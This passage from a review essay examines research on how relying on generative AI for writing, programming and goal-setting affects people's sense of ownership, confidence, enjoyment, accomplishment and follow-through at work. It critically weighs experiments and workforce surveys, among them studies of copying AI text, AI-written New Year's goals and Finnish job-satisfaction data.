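Research on teaching often finds the opposite. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students became more motivated when their teaching included AI. In those studies, AI gave students feedback and made hard material more manageable, whereas Wu and colleagues' participants used it to produce a piece of work and then had to work without it. A student could find a subject more interesting because a chatbot explains it well, and still be bored writing an essay the chatbot could have written.

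People may feel the contrast between their own effort and AI's even without using AI. For *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), Tran, Harper and Price interviewed 13 engineering students on an introductory programming course. One, who found coding exciting, said it was "kind of demoralizing" to spend so long on something that an AI could do in three seconds. Another, who found coding very rewarding, called this "really demotivating". If people compare their own effort with what AI could do, the contrast may not fade, because the chatbot remains available. In that case, the contrast and lasting harm would not be entirely separate possibilities.

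### Copying and drafting first

Wu and colleagues compared using AI with not using it. In *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning* (2026), Lee and colleagues also compared two ways of using it. Their preregistered experiment had 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management do writing tasks that suited their jobs.

The researchers told one group to write the first text without AI, a second to copy what the AI produced, and a third to write a draft and then refine it with AI. Everyone then wrote a second text without AI. After each task, participants rated their ownership of the text, how meaningful it felt, their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result. They also rated their self-efficacy, which the researchers defined as confidence in doing the task without AI. The table compares the group that copied from AI with the group that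 wrote both texts without it.

| Measure | After copying the first text | After writing the second text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nearly 20% lower | No lasting drop reported |
| Self-efficacy | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaning | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Enjoyment | Higher | Fell sharply |
| Satisfaction with the result | Higher | 21% lower |

While people were copying from the AI, they rated their enjoyment and satisfaction up to 29% higher than people who wrote for themselves. But they also felt less able to do the task and less attached to the result. A manager who asked them at that point how they liked the tool would have heard positive answers despite these effects.

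It makes sense that ownership recovered and self-efficacy didn't. Ownership is a feeling about a particular text, and everyone had written the second text themselves. Self-efficacy is a belief about one's ability. On Bandura's account, finishing a text alone should have strengthened that belief, but nobody told participants whether their second text was any good. People who had just watched an AI write the first one may have judged their own attempt a failure, as the fall in satisfaction suggests. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks people also felt less needed after seeing that AI could do the task well.

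Practice may explain part of the gap in self-efficacy. People who wrote the first text alone had some practice by the time they rated their confidence, and by the end they had written two texts, while the copiers had written one. People who drafted first had practised too. Some of the 10% could therefore be confidence the other groups gained rather than confidence the copiers lost. We can't tell how much, because the published figures compare the groups only with each other and don't show how each group's confidence changed from before the first task.

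The experiment shows that lower self-efficacy can outlast the use of AI by several minutes, but whether it lasts until the next morning is unknown. Penn State's press release says, based on the results after the second task, that the damage "cannot be easily undone" by going back to working without AI. But people went back to working without AI for only one short task, and the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes.

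The results for meaning also mainly concern single tasks rather than whole jobs. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the meaning of a task, or how significant or worthwhile a particular activity seems, from the meaning of work, which is a judgement about one's whole job. People who have just pasted in a text that a researcher asked for can mainly judge the task. An employee could find copying a press release pointless and still think that running the press office matters.

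People who drafted first and then used AI had similar levels of self-efficacy, ownership and meaning to those who worked alone. They also avoided much of the later drop in satisfaction. This is encouraging for people who use chatbots to improve their own drafts, but each group had only about 90 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss.

Lee and colleagues assigned people to copy AI-written text. This is a strength, because people who choose to copy may already be less confident or less interested in the task. But it makes the study less like work, where people usually decide for themselves when a text isn't worth their time. Being told not to contribute may feel worse than choosing not to, or it may feel better, because the instruction gives people an excuse.

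A follow-up survey asked 270 people about their real use of AI, including for tasks other than writing, and found similar patterns. This makes it less likely that the experiment's results come only from its artificial instructions. But unlike the experiment, the survey can't rule out that people who are less confident to begin with copy more.

### Confidence in oneself or in the tool

Succeeding with a chatbot may well build confidence, but not necessarily in oneself. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) gives the example of a student who has AI write an email and gets a warm, prompt reply. The student learns that the AI writes good emails. With practice, they may develop the useful skill of getting good emails from it without becoming better at writing them. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which students received support that guided their writing without doing it for them,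 and afterwards felt more confident in their own writing.

Questions about confidence are ambiguous unless they specify whether people can use AI. When Tran and colleagues asked one student how confident she was that effort would bring good results, she replied, "Like, with AI or without AI?" She thought she would probably fail the class without it. Another student rated his skills at eight with AI and six without it. Five of the 13 students described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI.

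The student who expected to fail believed she would learn more by working alone but didn't feel able to. She studied more than she thought she needed to because she wanted to be sure that she knew the material and it was "not just AI". Tran and colleagues suggest that this could form a feedback loop, in which relying on AI leaves people less able to work alone, so they feel they need it more. A classmate who had noticed the same danger said she avoided it by using AI only rarely, to understand things better. Two other students, one of whom limited his use of AI, were as confident as ever. One of the two thought that students who know nothing about a subject can't get much out of AI.

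A much larger survey found a similar division among adults. Asianet Newsable's *Overreliance on AI Makes You Underconfident At Work, New Study Warns* (2026) describes a study of 1,923 people, led by Sarah Baldeo of Middlesex University. Those who questioned, changed or rejected AI suggestions were more confident in their own thinking and felt more ownership of their ideas. Asianet Newsable notes that this is a correlation. The confidence could easily come first, because it takes some confidence to challenge a fluent AI.

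### When AI makes work more enjoyable

In one of the first experiments with ChatGPT at work, people who could use it enjoyed their writing tasks more, by half a standard deviation (Noy and Zhang, 2023, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task without ChatGPT, and half could use it, in a version based on GPT-3.5, for the second. Those with ChatGPT also finished 40% faster and produced work that evaluators rated 18% higher.

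People in this experiment who had access to ChatGPT could use it as they liked, and most did roughly what Lee and colleagues required their copiers to do. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and another 53% said they had edited it, but most of the edits were superficial. The researchers paid bonuses for quality, and editing didn't improve the grades, so copying was a sensible choice and apparently an enjoyable one.

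When Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again after two weeks and after two months, the groups no longer differed in enjoyment. They concluded that the earlier difference reflected people's first experiences with the technology. Two-thirds of the participants had never used ChatGPT, and 30% had never heard of it. Nikolova and colleagues cite the result as a rise in job satisfaction that disappeared after two weeks.

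The two-week follow-up provides little evidence about whether people who use chatbots regularly stop enjoying them. Only 34% of those who had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the others. The follow-up shows that one pleasant session with a chatbot doesn't change how people feel about their work for long, which is unsurprising. The novelty that Noy and Zhang measured has also largely worn off by now.

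According to an online summary of the working paper, people with ChatGPT also reported higher self-efficacy. This result may differ from the drop that Lee and colleagues found because they asked about working without AI. People who have just done well with ChatGPT may be thinking of what they can do with it when they answer a general question about their ability.

AI seems more likely to reduce enjoyment when the task is creative. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025) had 225 university students do a creative writing task with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it put in less effort, found the task easier and wrote more creatively, as measured by the number and variety of their ideas. But they enjoyed the task less and saw less value in it. People also told Carson and colleagues that they were less intrinsically motivated to make creative works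 with AI than alone.

One explanation is that people like help with chores and dislike help with things they already enjoy. This would fit Ryan and Deci's point that people have intrinsic motivation to lose only when an activity interests them. But the professionals and the students differed in much more than the task. The professionals were paid for the quality of the result, so they had good reason to welcome anything that improved it quickly. There are also exceptions, such as one of the engineering students, who built computer games for fun and said that AI made his personal projects more enjoyable. He had never much liked his coursework.

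### Confirming, outlining or sharing the work

How people divide creative work with AI also affects how satisfying they find it. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT on the next, in sessions of 105 minutes. On the second day, they randomly assigned the students to one of three arrangements:

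- **Confirming:** the AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story, and the student could only accept or reject what it produced.
- **Outlining:** the student came up with the idea and the outline alone, and the AI did the drafting and editing.
- **Sharing:** the student and the AI worked together from the first idea to the last edit.

Students who only confirmed were less satisfied with the writing process than the other students and rated it as less flexible and less effective. They were also less satisfied with the AI's help, although they credited it with a larger share of the story. One described feeling "super removed from the content of the story." All three arrangements took about the same time, so confirming didn't save time.

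Hosanagar and Ahn assigned the arrangements at random, so the ratings from the second day are a fair comparison between groups. The change since the first day is less clear. Among students who confirmed, the average rating for flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7, with no comparable fall in the other groups. But the differences between groups in the size of the change were not statistically significant.

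Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that copiers were more satisfied than people who wrote alone. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues compared passive use with writing alone, while Hosanagar and Ahn mainly compared it with better ways of using AI. Quality may also matter, because it is easier to be satisfied with a text you didn't write when it is better than the one you would have written. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, readers found the stories that students merely confirmed slightly less interesting than the ones the same students had written alone (4.72 versus 4.96 out of 7).

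Students who wrote only the outline were about as satisfied as those who shared the work throughout. In the essay experiment that compared AI help at different stages, ownership fell most when the AI turned people's outlines into finished text. A writer may therefore be happy to write only the outline and still feel that the text isn't quite theirs. One of Hosanagar and Ahn's students said that the story stayed "aligned with my vision", while another complained that the AI's draft "just didn't have my voice."

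Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist as AI improves, because they think the differences come from a desire to exercise agency and judgement. They used GPT-3.5, and some of the students who confirmed complained that its stories were "generic" or "flat". A better model could fix that, but not the complaint about feeling removed from the story. Hosanagar and Ahn had also told students in this group not to offer their own ideas, whereas a writer at home who had an idea would presumably type it in.

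### Feeling that one has accomplished something

People can enjoy working with AI and be satisfied with the result but still not feel that they accomplished anything. One student in Tran and colleagues' study found programming more enjoyable with AI because it was easier, but felt "less accomplished" afterwards because she hadn't done it herself. A questionnaire that measured only enjoyment would have missed her lower sense of accomplishment.

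Eight of the 13 students said AI made them feel less accomplished, and those who relied on it more described a greater loss. One who had AI generate code said the feeling of having done it alone was replaced by "well, I guess I got it done." Another thought there was a threshold of use below which people would "still feel the same amount of accomplishment". But a student who used AI only when he was stuck in the lab said it still took something away, because he was stubborn and liked to work things out for himself.

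The students' accounts of working without AI suggest why. Several enjoyed programming because it was hard. One said succeeding after a very long struggle was "super gratifying". Another found the solution to a bug in a dream and was more excited than he had been in any course that semester. AI removes much of this struggle and seems to remove some of the reward too.

However, struggle is only rewarding if it ends. One student said that powering through a problem made him feel good about himself, but that being stuck was not enjoyable at all. As with the IKEA boxes, help that lets someone finish could add to the reward.

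The 13 students all attended one university, and programming was not the main skill most of them were learning. The interviewer also showed them a one-minute video of AI writing code and then asked directly how AI had affected their enjoyment, which may have led some of them to look for ways it had declined.

Professional programmers were more neutral. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers rated their agreement with statements about AI at work from 1 to 5. They averaged 4.32 for AI making them more productive and 4.05 for it making their work less strenuous, but only 2.91 for "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work", with which ten of them disagreed. Since 3 is the neutral answer, developers on average reported almost no gain in fulfilment. This doesn't mean they reported a loss, because someone who feels exactly as fulfilled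 as before should also disagree with the statement.

The young professionals on the Munich course reported a similar gap in their diaries. They rated their productivity highly on far more days than they did their sense of accomplishment. But these ratings cover only days when they used ChatGPT, so they can't show whether people would have felt more accomplished without it.

The closest thing to experimental evidence is about pride. After the story experiment, Hosanagar and Ahn had an AI model analyse 270 essays in which students reflected on the work. Students who had only confirmed the AI's choices expressed less pride in their stories than the other students, and some said they were "far from proud of" the result. The difference is suggestive, because the researchers compared ten themes and it would narrowly miss statistical significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. All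 the students had made their stories with ChatGPT, so the comparison is between ways of using AI.

The experiments in which people first used AI and then worked alone don't show whether people feel more accomplished for having done the later work themselves, even while they are bored and unhappy with what they wrote. Wu and colleagues reported on control, motivation and boredom, and Lee and colleagues asked about enjoyment and satisfaction with the result.

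## Do people do less for work that feels less their own?

Most of the evidence on ownership, confidence and enjoyment comes from what people say they feel. The analyst's employer would have more reason to care if those feelings changed how she worked. If she thinks of the sales report as the chatbot's, she might stop checking its figures, or she might check them as carefully as ever because her name is on the cover.

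Researchers can only test this by giving people something to do after the AI has finished. In the most direct test so far, people had two weeks to act on personal goals that an AI had written for them.

### Goals written by an AI

*Optimized but Unowned* reports a preregistered experiment in early 2026 with 470 US adults who had not yet made a New Year's resolution. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had been rewarding and frustrating. One group then read a short explanation of "SMART" goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words. The other group received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections and had to retype them word for word, so both groups typed about the same amount.

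A second AI model scored every goal against the SMART criteria. The AI's goals averaged 4.69 out of 5 and people's own goals averaged 3.70, a gap of 2.26 standard deviations. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But people's ratings on scales from 1 to 7 show that they felt much less attached to the AI's goals.

| Rating | Own goals | AI's goals | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
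| Psychological ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 |

People were less confident of achieving the AI's goals, even though they thought those goals were easier. The researchers had expected well-formed goals to make people at least as confident of success. People's sense of ownership of the AI's goals averaged just above the middle of the scale and varied widely, so some people accepted them as their own.

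Two weeks later, 332 people came back, in similar proportions from both groups. When first asked to recall their goals, people who had written their own did so more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines, which could have made them easier to remember. The researchers then showed people each goal, asked whether they had taken "at least one concrete action" towards it, and had anyone who said yes describe the action. People who had written their own goals reported acting on an average of 1.95 of the three, compared with 1.43 for people with AI goals. The share who reported acting on at least two goals was 72.8% among people who had written their own and 46.6% among those with AI goals.

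This measures only whether people started, so someone who bought running shoes counts the same as someone who ran every morning. The answers are also self-reports, and people may be more embarrassed to admit neglecting a goal they wrote themselves, which would exaggerate the gap. But having to describe the action probably discouraged some false answers, and a fair amount of exaggeration would not erase a gap of 26 percentage points.

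The researchers attribute the loss of motivation to AI authorship, but the experiment can't separate the effect of who worded the goals from the effect of who chose them. People who wrote their own goals also chose what to aim for, while the AI chose for everyone else, based on little more than a short reflection. Someone who complained of being tired all year might have received a goal about going to bed earlier when they wanted a new job. People writing their own goals could also pick things they already half intended to do. Separating the two effects would require a group who chose their own aims and left only the wording to the AI.

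The gap in commitment did not grow over the two weeks. Commitment to people's own goals fell by 0.41 points, while commitment to the AI's goals fell by 0.05. The researchers suggest that commitment to the AI's goals was already too low to fall much further, but it averaged about 4.5 out of 7, so it could have fallen much more. People may instead have been too optimistic about their own goals in January. Ownership of the AI's goals also hardly changed, so people had not come to see them as theirs.

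### Did the loss of ownership cause the inaction?

The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in action was due to differences in ownership. They first estimated how much less ownership people felt when the AI wrote their goals. Then, among people whose goals came from the same source, they estimated how much more likely those who felt more ownership were to act. Multiplying the two estimates showed that ownership could explain 32% of the gap.

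That figure is very uncertain. The part explained by ownership was 0.41 on the model's scale, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.02 to 0.81, so ownership could explain almost none of the gap or much of it. Even if the estimate is right, about two-thirds of the gap has some other explanation. For example, people might have forgotten the AI's goals or never have wanted to achieve them.

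People rated their ownership before they could act on their goals, so acting can't have caused the ratings. The researchers therefore call the causal direction "unambiguous". But a third factor could still have caused both the feeling of ownership and the action. A goal that suits somebody's life will probably feel more like theirs and also be easier to act on, even if the feeling itself has no effect. The researchers controlled who wrote the goals but not how well the goals suited people.

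Ownership seems to explain far more of the gaps in commitment, confidence and importance (between 84% and 108%). A share above 100% means that the gap reverses after allowing for ownership. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because people answered all the questions in one sitting and some of the questions were alike. For example, one ownership statement was "I feel like these are *my* goals", and the importance statement was "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want". People who agree with one are very likely to agree with the other.

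The SMART scores, by contrast, explained none of the gaps in commitment, confidence or importance. *Optimized but Unowned* concludes that ownership, rather than the quality of the goal, drives motivation. However, the AI's goals all had almost the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.14 on a five-point scale, so the analysis could hardly detect whether a better-formed goal motivates people more. People might well benefit from a well-formed goal if they had chosen it themselves.

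People with low general self-efficacy, meaning little confidence in their ability to deal with whatever happens, lost more of their sense of ownership, and their commitment also fell more. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger for people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy than for people one standard deviation above it. The researchers call this a "troubling paradox", because people who doubt themselves are the most likely to ask an AI for help.

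The paradox may be weaker in practice. Nobody in the experiment asked for help, and people who turn to a chatbot because they are stuck may welcome a suggested goal that would annoy them if they hadn't asked for it. The reported pattern also concerns ownership and commitment, not what people did in the following two weeks. General self-efficacy had only a minor influence, since letting the loss of ownership depend on it explained just another 1.5% of the variation in ownership.

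### When people keep their own goals

A chatbot can also help people work out what they want. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed people in the UK and the US to set three goals for the coming month in one of three ways. Some typed their goals straight into an app. Others first answered written questions about their career, their priorities and what gave them energy. The rest discussed the same subjects for about 22 minutes with an AI career coach based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which then helped them formulate their goals.

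Two weeks later, people rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the 323 people in the analysis, the average was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no help. The coach's advantage over no help was modest but statistically significant (d = 0.33). Its advantage over the written questions was tiny (d = 0.08) and could easily be due to chance.

So AI help with goals doesn't have to make people do less. Much of the benefit may come from spending 20 minutes thinking about their goals, which doesn't require an AI. But the comparison is slightly biased against the coach. The app forced people to spend at least 20 minutes on the written questions, and 53 of them quit during the first session, compared with 31 in the other two groups combined. Those who stayed may have been unusually determined, which would make the questions look more effective than they were.

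The coach did not increase people's commitment or bring their goals closer to their interests and values. It did make them feel more accountable, meaning that they expected to have to answer for their progress. Schimpf and colleagues estimate that this feeling added 0.15 points of progress compared with the written questions. But the coach's total advantage over the questions was only 0.11 points, and the trial did not establish that this advantage was real. Even so, accountability may give people a reason to act that doesn't depend on ownership, because they expect somebody, or even a chatbot, to ask about what they did.

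Leon's users made progress, while GPT-5.2's goals made people less likely to act. This suggests that people do less when the AI takes over the goal, but no experiment has compared the two directly. The Leon study asked people how much progress they had made, while the GPT-5.2 study asked whether they had done anything at all. No one measured ownership for either the coach or the written questions.

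There is also some evidence that AI help can discourage people from pursuing a goal they chose themselves. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), 543 people in the UK chose a goal, such as running a marathon or learning to program in Python, and planned when and how they would act on it. Some used a basic chatbot that worked like a form. Others used chatbots that gave different kinds of help, and the one that gave the most help guided people through each step, suggested examples and asked for missing details.

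On a scale from 0 to 4, goals averaged 2.15 for specificity with the form and 3.62 with the most helpful chatbot. Yet people who used that chatbot had a weaker intention to act, by about half a standard deviation. Their commitment was also slightly lower, though that could be chance. One possible explanation is that people felt the chatbot was taking over. Another is that writing down which mornings you will run, and how far, makes you notice how much a marathon requires, in which case the weaker intention might be more realistic.

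The researchers didn't follow up with people, so it isn't known whether they did less. Leon also made people's goals much more specific, and its users still reported more progress than people who had no help. A dip in enthusiasm a few minutes after planning may not last, or may not matter much.

### Believing that AI did the creative part

People at work often only have to judge what an AI has written, not carry it out. Nikolova and colleagues tested whether people contribute less of their own when they believe AI has already done the creative part. In early 2025, 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people from nationally representative panels helped choose a slogan for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans. Roughly half believed a marketing professional had written them, and the others believed AI marketing software had.

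People rated how meaningful they found the task before and after judging the slogans. On average, their ratings fell whoever they were told had written the slogans, but the AI label made the fall larger by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect. This effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two countries, not in either country alone. When they compared the final ratings instead of the change, the effect was 0.05 standard deviations and could more easily have been due to chance.

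At the end, the survey invited people to offer a slogan of their own. About 26% did so, and the AI label lowered that proportion by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms. (The researchers' Brookings summary, *When people think AI did the creative work*, mistakenly calls this a 13% increase at one point.) The fall was 4.4 points among Dutch participants and about half a point among Americans, but a difference of that size between the two countries could be chance.

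Brookings also stresses that participants judged work they thought AI had made, rather than using AI themselves. The results are also hard to apply to ownership because the slogans belonged to somebody else in both groups and the researchers didn't ask how much ownership anyone felt. People may have kept their ideas to themselves because the task no longer felt like theirs, or because they assumed software could produce as many slogans as the campaign needed.

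Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story, supposedly typical of the novelist Jason Brown. GPT-4 had written it, but only half of the readers knew that. Those who knew rated the story lower, particularly for authenticity. But they spent about as long reading it as the others, and were willing to give up as much money or time to find out how it ended.

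Most participants (542) were willing to work for at least a minute to read the ending. After reading it, they had one minute to copy out a text. People who knew that AI had written the story copied 19.4% more words than those who believed a human had written it, according to the paper. The detailed results show a difference of 3.3 words on an average of 19.2, which is closer to 17%. When Abel and Johnson limited the influence of extreme scores, the difference shrank to 1.7 words and was no longer statistically significant. Nearly a fifth of the people who believed the author was human copied no words, so the average depends heavily on how many people did any copying.

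The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of effort. Copying text was routine, and people had already agreed to do it for a minute in order to read the story's ending. They could only choose how fast to type, and their typing added nothing to the story. Offering a slogan was optional and required an idea, and the slogan would have competed with the ones the AI had supposedly written. Believing that AI can do creative work might make people's own slogans seem pointless to them without making them type any slower. Abel and Johnson compared the number of words copied only as an additional check on whether readers of the "AI" story were secretly dissatisfied with it.

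Reich and Teeny found that more people volunteered to write a story after reading one labeled "AI". This is harder to reconcile with the slogan result, because writing a story is also optional and creative. But the AI label had made those participants more confident that they could do better. Writing a story can also be fun, while a campaign has little use for a fourth slogan unless it is better than the first three. On this evidence, an AI label can make people contribute more or less depending on what they are contributing to.

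### Work that is finished once submitted

The goals experiment remains the strongest evidence that people do less when something feels less like theirs. But a goal to exercise is only useful if someone then exercises, whereas the analyst's report has largely served its purpose once her manager has read it. *Optimized but Unowned* makes a similar contrast with emails, which are finished when people send them, and suggests that the harm from low ownership is then "mostly social". Because many reports also leave nothing further to do, the fall from 72.8% to 46.6% doesn't estimate how much less people would do for AI-written reports.

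The same researchers expect their result to extend to other things that people have to act on and that are tied to who they are, such as plans made in therapy, study plans and career plans. Some ordinary work also requires people to act on it later. If the analyst's report recommends visiting five customers whose orders have fallen, she may have to visit them herself. Software also needs attention long after it is delivered. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) argues that innovation depends on people being motivated to put ideas into practice, so it could be harmful if they don't feel that AI-generated ideas are theirs. This argument gives a reason to expect a problem, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

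Even so, visiting customers differs from keeping a New Year's resolution, because employees routinely carry out plans that other people wrote. *Optimized but Unowned* argues that classical goal-setting theory assumed people set their own goals, but also notes that the theory's founders, Locke and Latham, included goals assigned by others. A goal from a manager usually comes with a reason to accept it, such as pay, a promotion or not letting colleagues down. The goals from GPT-5.2 came with no such reason, and nobody would have minded if people ignored them. The analyst may well visit all five customers because her manager will ask how it went, just as Leon's users seem to have felt answerable to a chatbot.

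This assumes she still feels responsible for a plan she didn't write. Rose and colleagues found that people who wrote with AI felt less ownership of the text and less responsibility for it. If that also happens at work, managers might have to check on people more than they used to.

Low ownership seems most likely to affect things no manager asks about. The analyst might not reread the figures, or might notice a mistake a week later and not correct it. Researchers could test this by having people hand in work made with or without AI, telling them about a possible error, and seeing who goes back to fix it. None of these experiments did this. Wu and colleagues' participants lost motivation after they stopped using ChatGPT, but they were doing a new task, so the finding is weak evidence of how well people look after work they have already handed in.

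## Do these costs appear in ordinary working life?

Most of the experiments on ownership and confidence lasted no more than an hour or two. In one, people who copied AI text found the task nearly 10% less meaningful than people who wrote for themselves. If that happened to the analyst every working day, she might come to like her job less. Researchers can look for such a change by surveying employees. These surveys lack random assignment to AI use, but they cover real jobs, in which pay, colleagues and prospects matter as well as the tasks.

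### Whole workforces

The studies of whole workforces find little change. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) compares German workers in occupations exposed to AI with those in other occupations, using data from 2000 to 2020. Wellbeing had followed the same path in both groups before AI became widely available, so any harm from AI should have opened a gap afterwards. No sizeable gap in wellbeing or mental health appeared. If anything, the exposed workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs had become less physical.

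This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the data end two years before ChatGPT came out. The comparison is also based on occupation, so the exposed group included workers who never used AI. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (Khan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the German workers who used AI tools themselves reported somewhat lower satisfaction with their lives and jobs. The main result has also changed since a 2023 version, published by the labour economics network IZA, which reported lower job and life satisfaction among exposed workers. A finding that changes this much between versions probably depends on choices in the analysis, such as how to define exposure.

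*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey that asked 5,742 employees, representative of all Finnish wage earners, about their own use of AI. The survey measured job satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. It also measured work engagement, a more energetic feeling than satisfaction, with statements such as "I am enthusiastic about my work". The table compares people at workplaces that used AI with people at workplaces that didn't, before and after the researchers adjusted for occupation, education, health and other differences. An asterisk marks gaps too large to attribute to chance.

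| Outcome | Group | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | Used AI themselves | +0.13* | +0.05 |
| Job satisfaction | Only their colleagues used it | +0.10* | +0.03 |
| Work engagement | Used AI themselves | +0.22* | +0.10* |
| Work engagement | Only their colleagues used it | +0.12* | +0.04 |

Before adjustment, AI users appear happier with their jobs than non-users. Most of that difference disappears when they are compared with similar people, since managers and professionals use AI more than cleaners and drivers do. The remaining advantage is 0.05 points, with a plausible range from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of about 0.14. AI use is therefore unlikely to have caused a large average loss in job satisfaction among users, unless they would otherwise have been happier than colleagues in similar jobs.

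That exception is serious. Employees who already enjoy their work may be the first to try a new tool, and a list of occupations and qualifications doesn't measure enthusiasm. Existing enthusiasm could also explain the result for engagement. The 99 people who said it was "totally true" that AI was essential to their work were about a third of a standard deviation more engaged than people who didn't use AI at work. AI may have made them more absorbed in their work, or they may have made AI central to their jobs because they were already absorbed.

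Only 9% of the Finnish employees used AI at work, and the question covered speech recognition and machine translation as well as chatbots, so someone who dictated notes to a phone would count as a user. Bryson and colleagues say that with so few users they could have missed a link between AI use and job satisfaction. They also suggest that Finland's strong safety net may reduce the benefits and harms of AI, but testing that would require data from other countries.

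Bryson and colleagues cite other studies that used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. These studies found that satisfaction improved most in occupations with moderate exposure to AI and less where exposure was low or high. However, the reviewers were self-selected, and the studies inferred their exposure from their job titles. The Finnish sample avoids both problems but has too few heavy users to rule out a decline at high levels of use.

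By 2026, far more people used AI at work. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a nationally representative survey of 6,238 employed Americans from March 2026. About 52% had used AI at work. The survey covered 11 kinds of task, such as writing or generating ideas, and people who had used AI for more of them were slightly more satisfied with their lives. Each standard deviation increase in the number of tasks was associated with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher.

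People with higher counts were not more likely to be seriously distressed, but they were more likely to feel lonely at least some of the time. Perhaps people who can ask a chatbot stop asking their colleagues. The link with loneliness is uncertain because it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for income, education and where people lived. Before those adjustments, 28.0% of AI users and 24.8% of other workers felt lonely, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

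Life satisfaction is a poor substitute for job satisfaction. AI users were also much richer, with 42% living in households that earned at least $150,000 a year, compared with 17% of other workers. The researchers allowed for income, but only in four broad bands. The count of tasks also gives little information about how people use AI. Someone who has a chatbot write every report scores one, while someone who has tried it once for each of six tasks scores six.

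Khan and colleagues found a weak link in the other direction. Among 8,065 employees in 27 EU countries in spring 2024, those with more AI at work had slightly lower wellbeing. The employees reported how often automated systems carried out management activities, which is different from writing with a chatbot. The measure of wellbeing also included being able to pay bills. People whose employers gave them tools or training for new technology reported higher wellbeing, and this link was almost three times as strong as the one with AI.

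### Why a loss in an experiment might not show up in a job

One reason is that a change in a small part of the day has little effect on the whole. Suppose the analyst spends half an hour of an eight-hour day copying from a chatbot and finds that half-hour 10% less meaningful than before. If nothing else changes, her day becomes about 0.6% less meaningful, which no survey could detect. In *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* (Wen, Lei and Liu, 2025), 62% of 1,108 employees who had experience with AI used it for less than half an hour a day. If the analyst spent half her day copying, the same calculation would give a fall of 5%.

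Employees can also sometimes choose what to hand over. The copiers in the experiment had no choice, but many people in Wei and colleagues' survey had given AI their routine emails and formatting. Handing over a chore can make a job better even if the person feels no ownership of the result. The analyst might feel that none of her AI-written meeting notes are hers and be delighted about it. If surveyed, she would then report higher job satisfaction but less ownership of the notes.

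People may also get used to working with AI. The extra enjoyment that Noy and Zhang measured had gone within two weeks, and a loss could fade in the same way. But this wouldn't always mean that people had recovered. Someone who has stopped expecting to feel proud of their reports will no longer be disappointed, and will give the same answer on a five-point scale as someone whose pride has returned.

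The last possibility is that the people who minded most have left. Employee surveys reach only people who still have the job, so if programmers who hated reviewing AI code had moved into other work, those who remained would look content. The Finnish researchers have some evidence on this because they followed people from a 2018 survey. Those who feared then that technology would replace their work were no more likely than others to change occupation or go back to studying by 2023. They were more likely to become unemployed in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but not in other years. This counts against the idea that many unhappy workers left, but nearly all of those years came before ChatGPT. Fearing replacement is also a different reason to leave than no longer enjoying the work.

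Under all four explanations, the laboratory results could be correct even if job satisfaction stayed the same. The laboratory losses may also be too specific to matter much. Feeling that one text isn't yours, a few minutes after a stranger asked you to copy it, may have little to do with whether you like your job.

### Workplace surveys that disagree

Smaller surveys are more detailed, but their results conflict. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (Sun, Hu and Su, 2026) surveyed 516 people in China, mostly graduates, who used AI in their jobs. Participants first rated how much AI took part in their work. Two weeks later they rated how meaningful their work was and how confident they were in their own creativity, and two weeks after that they rated their engagement. Those who collaborated more with AI tended to find their work more meaningful (a correlation of 0.36), have more creative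 confidence (0.35) and be more engaged (0.43).

These relationships are fairly strong for a survey, and contrary to what the experiments would predict. But the study measured each feeling only once, so it can't show that anybody's work became more meaningful. Asking the questions in order, two weeks apart, doesn't solve this. If cheerful, committed employees both welcome AI and find their work meaningful, the same relationships would appear even if all the questions were asked on one afternoon.

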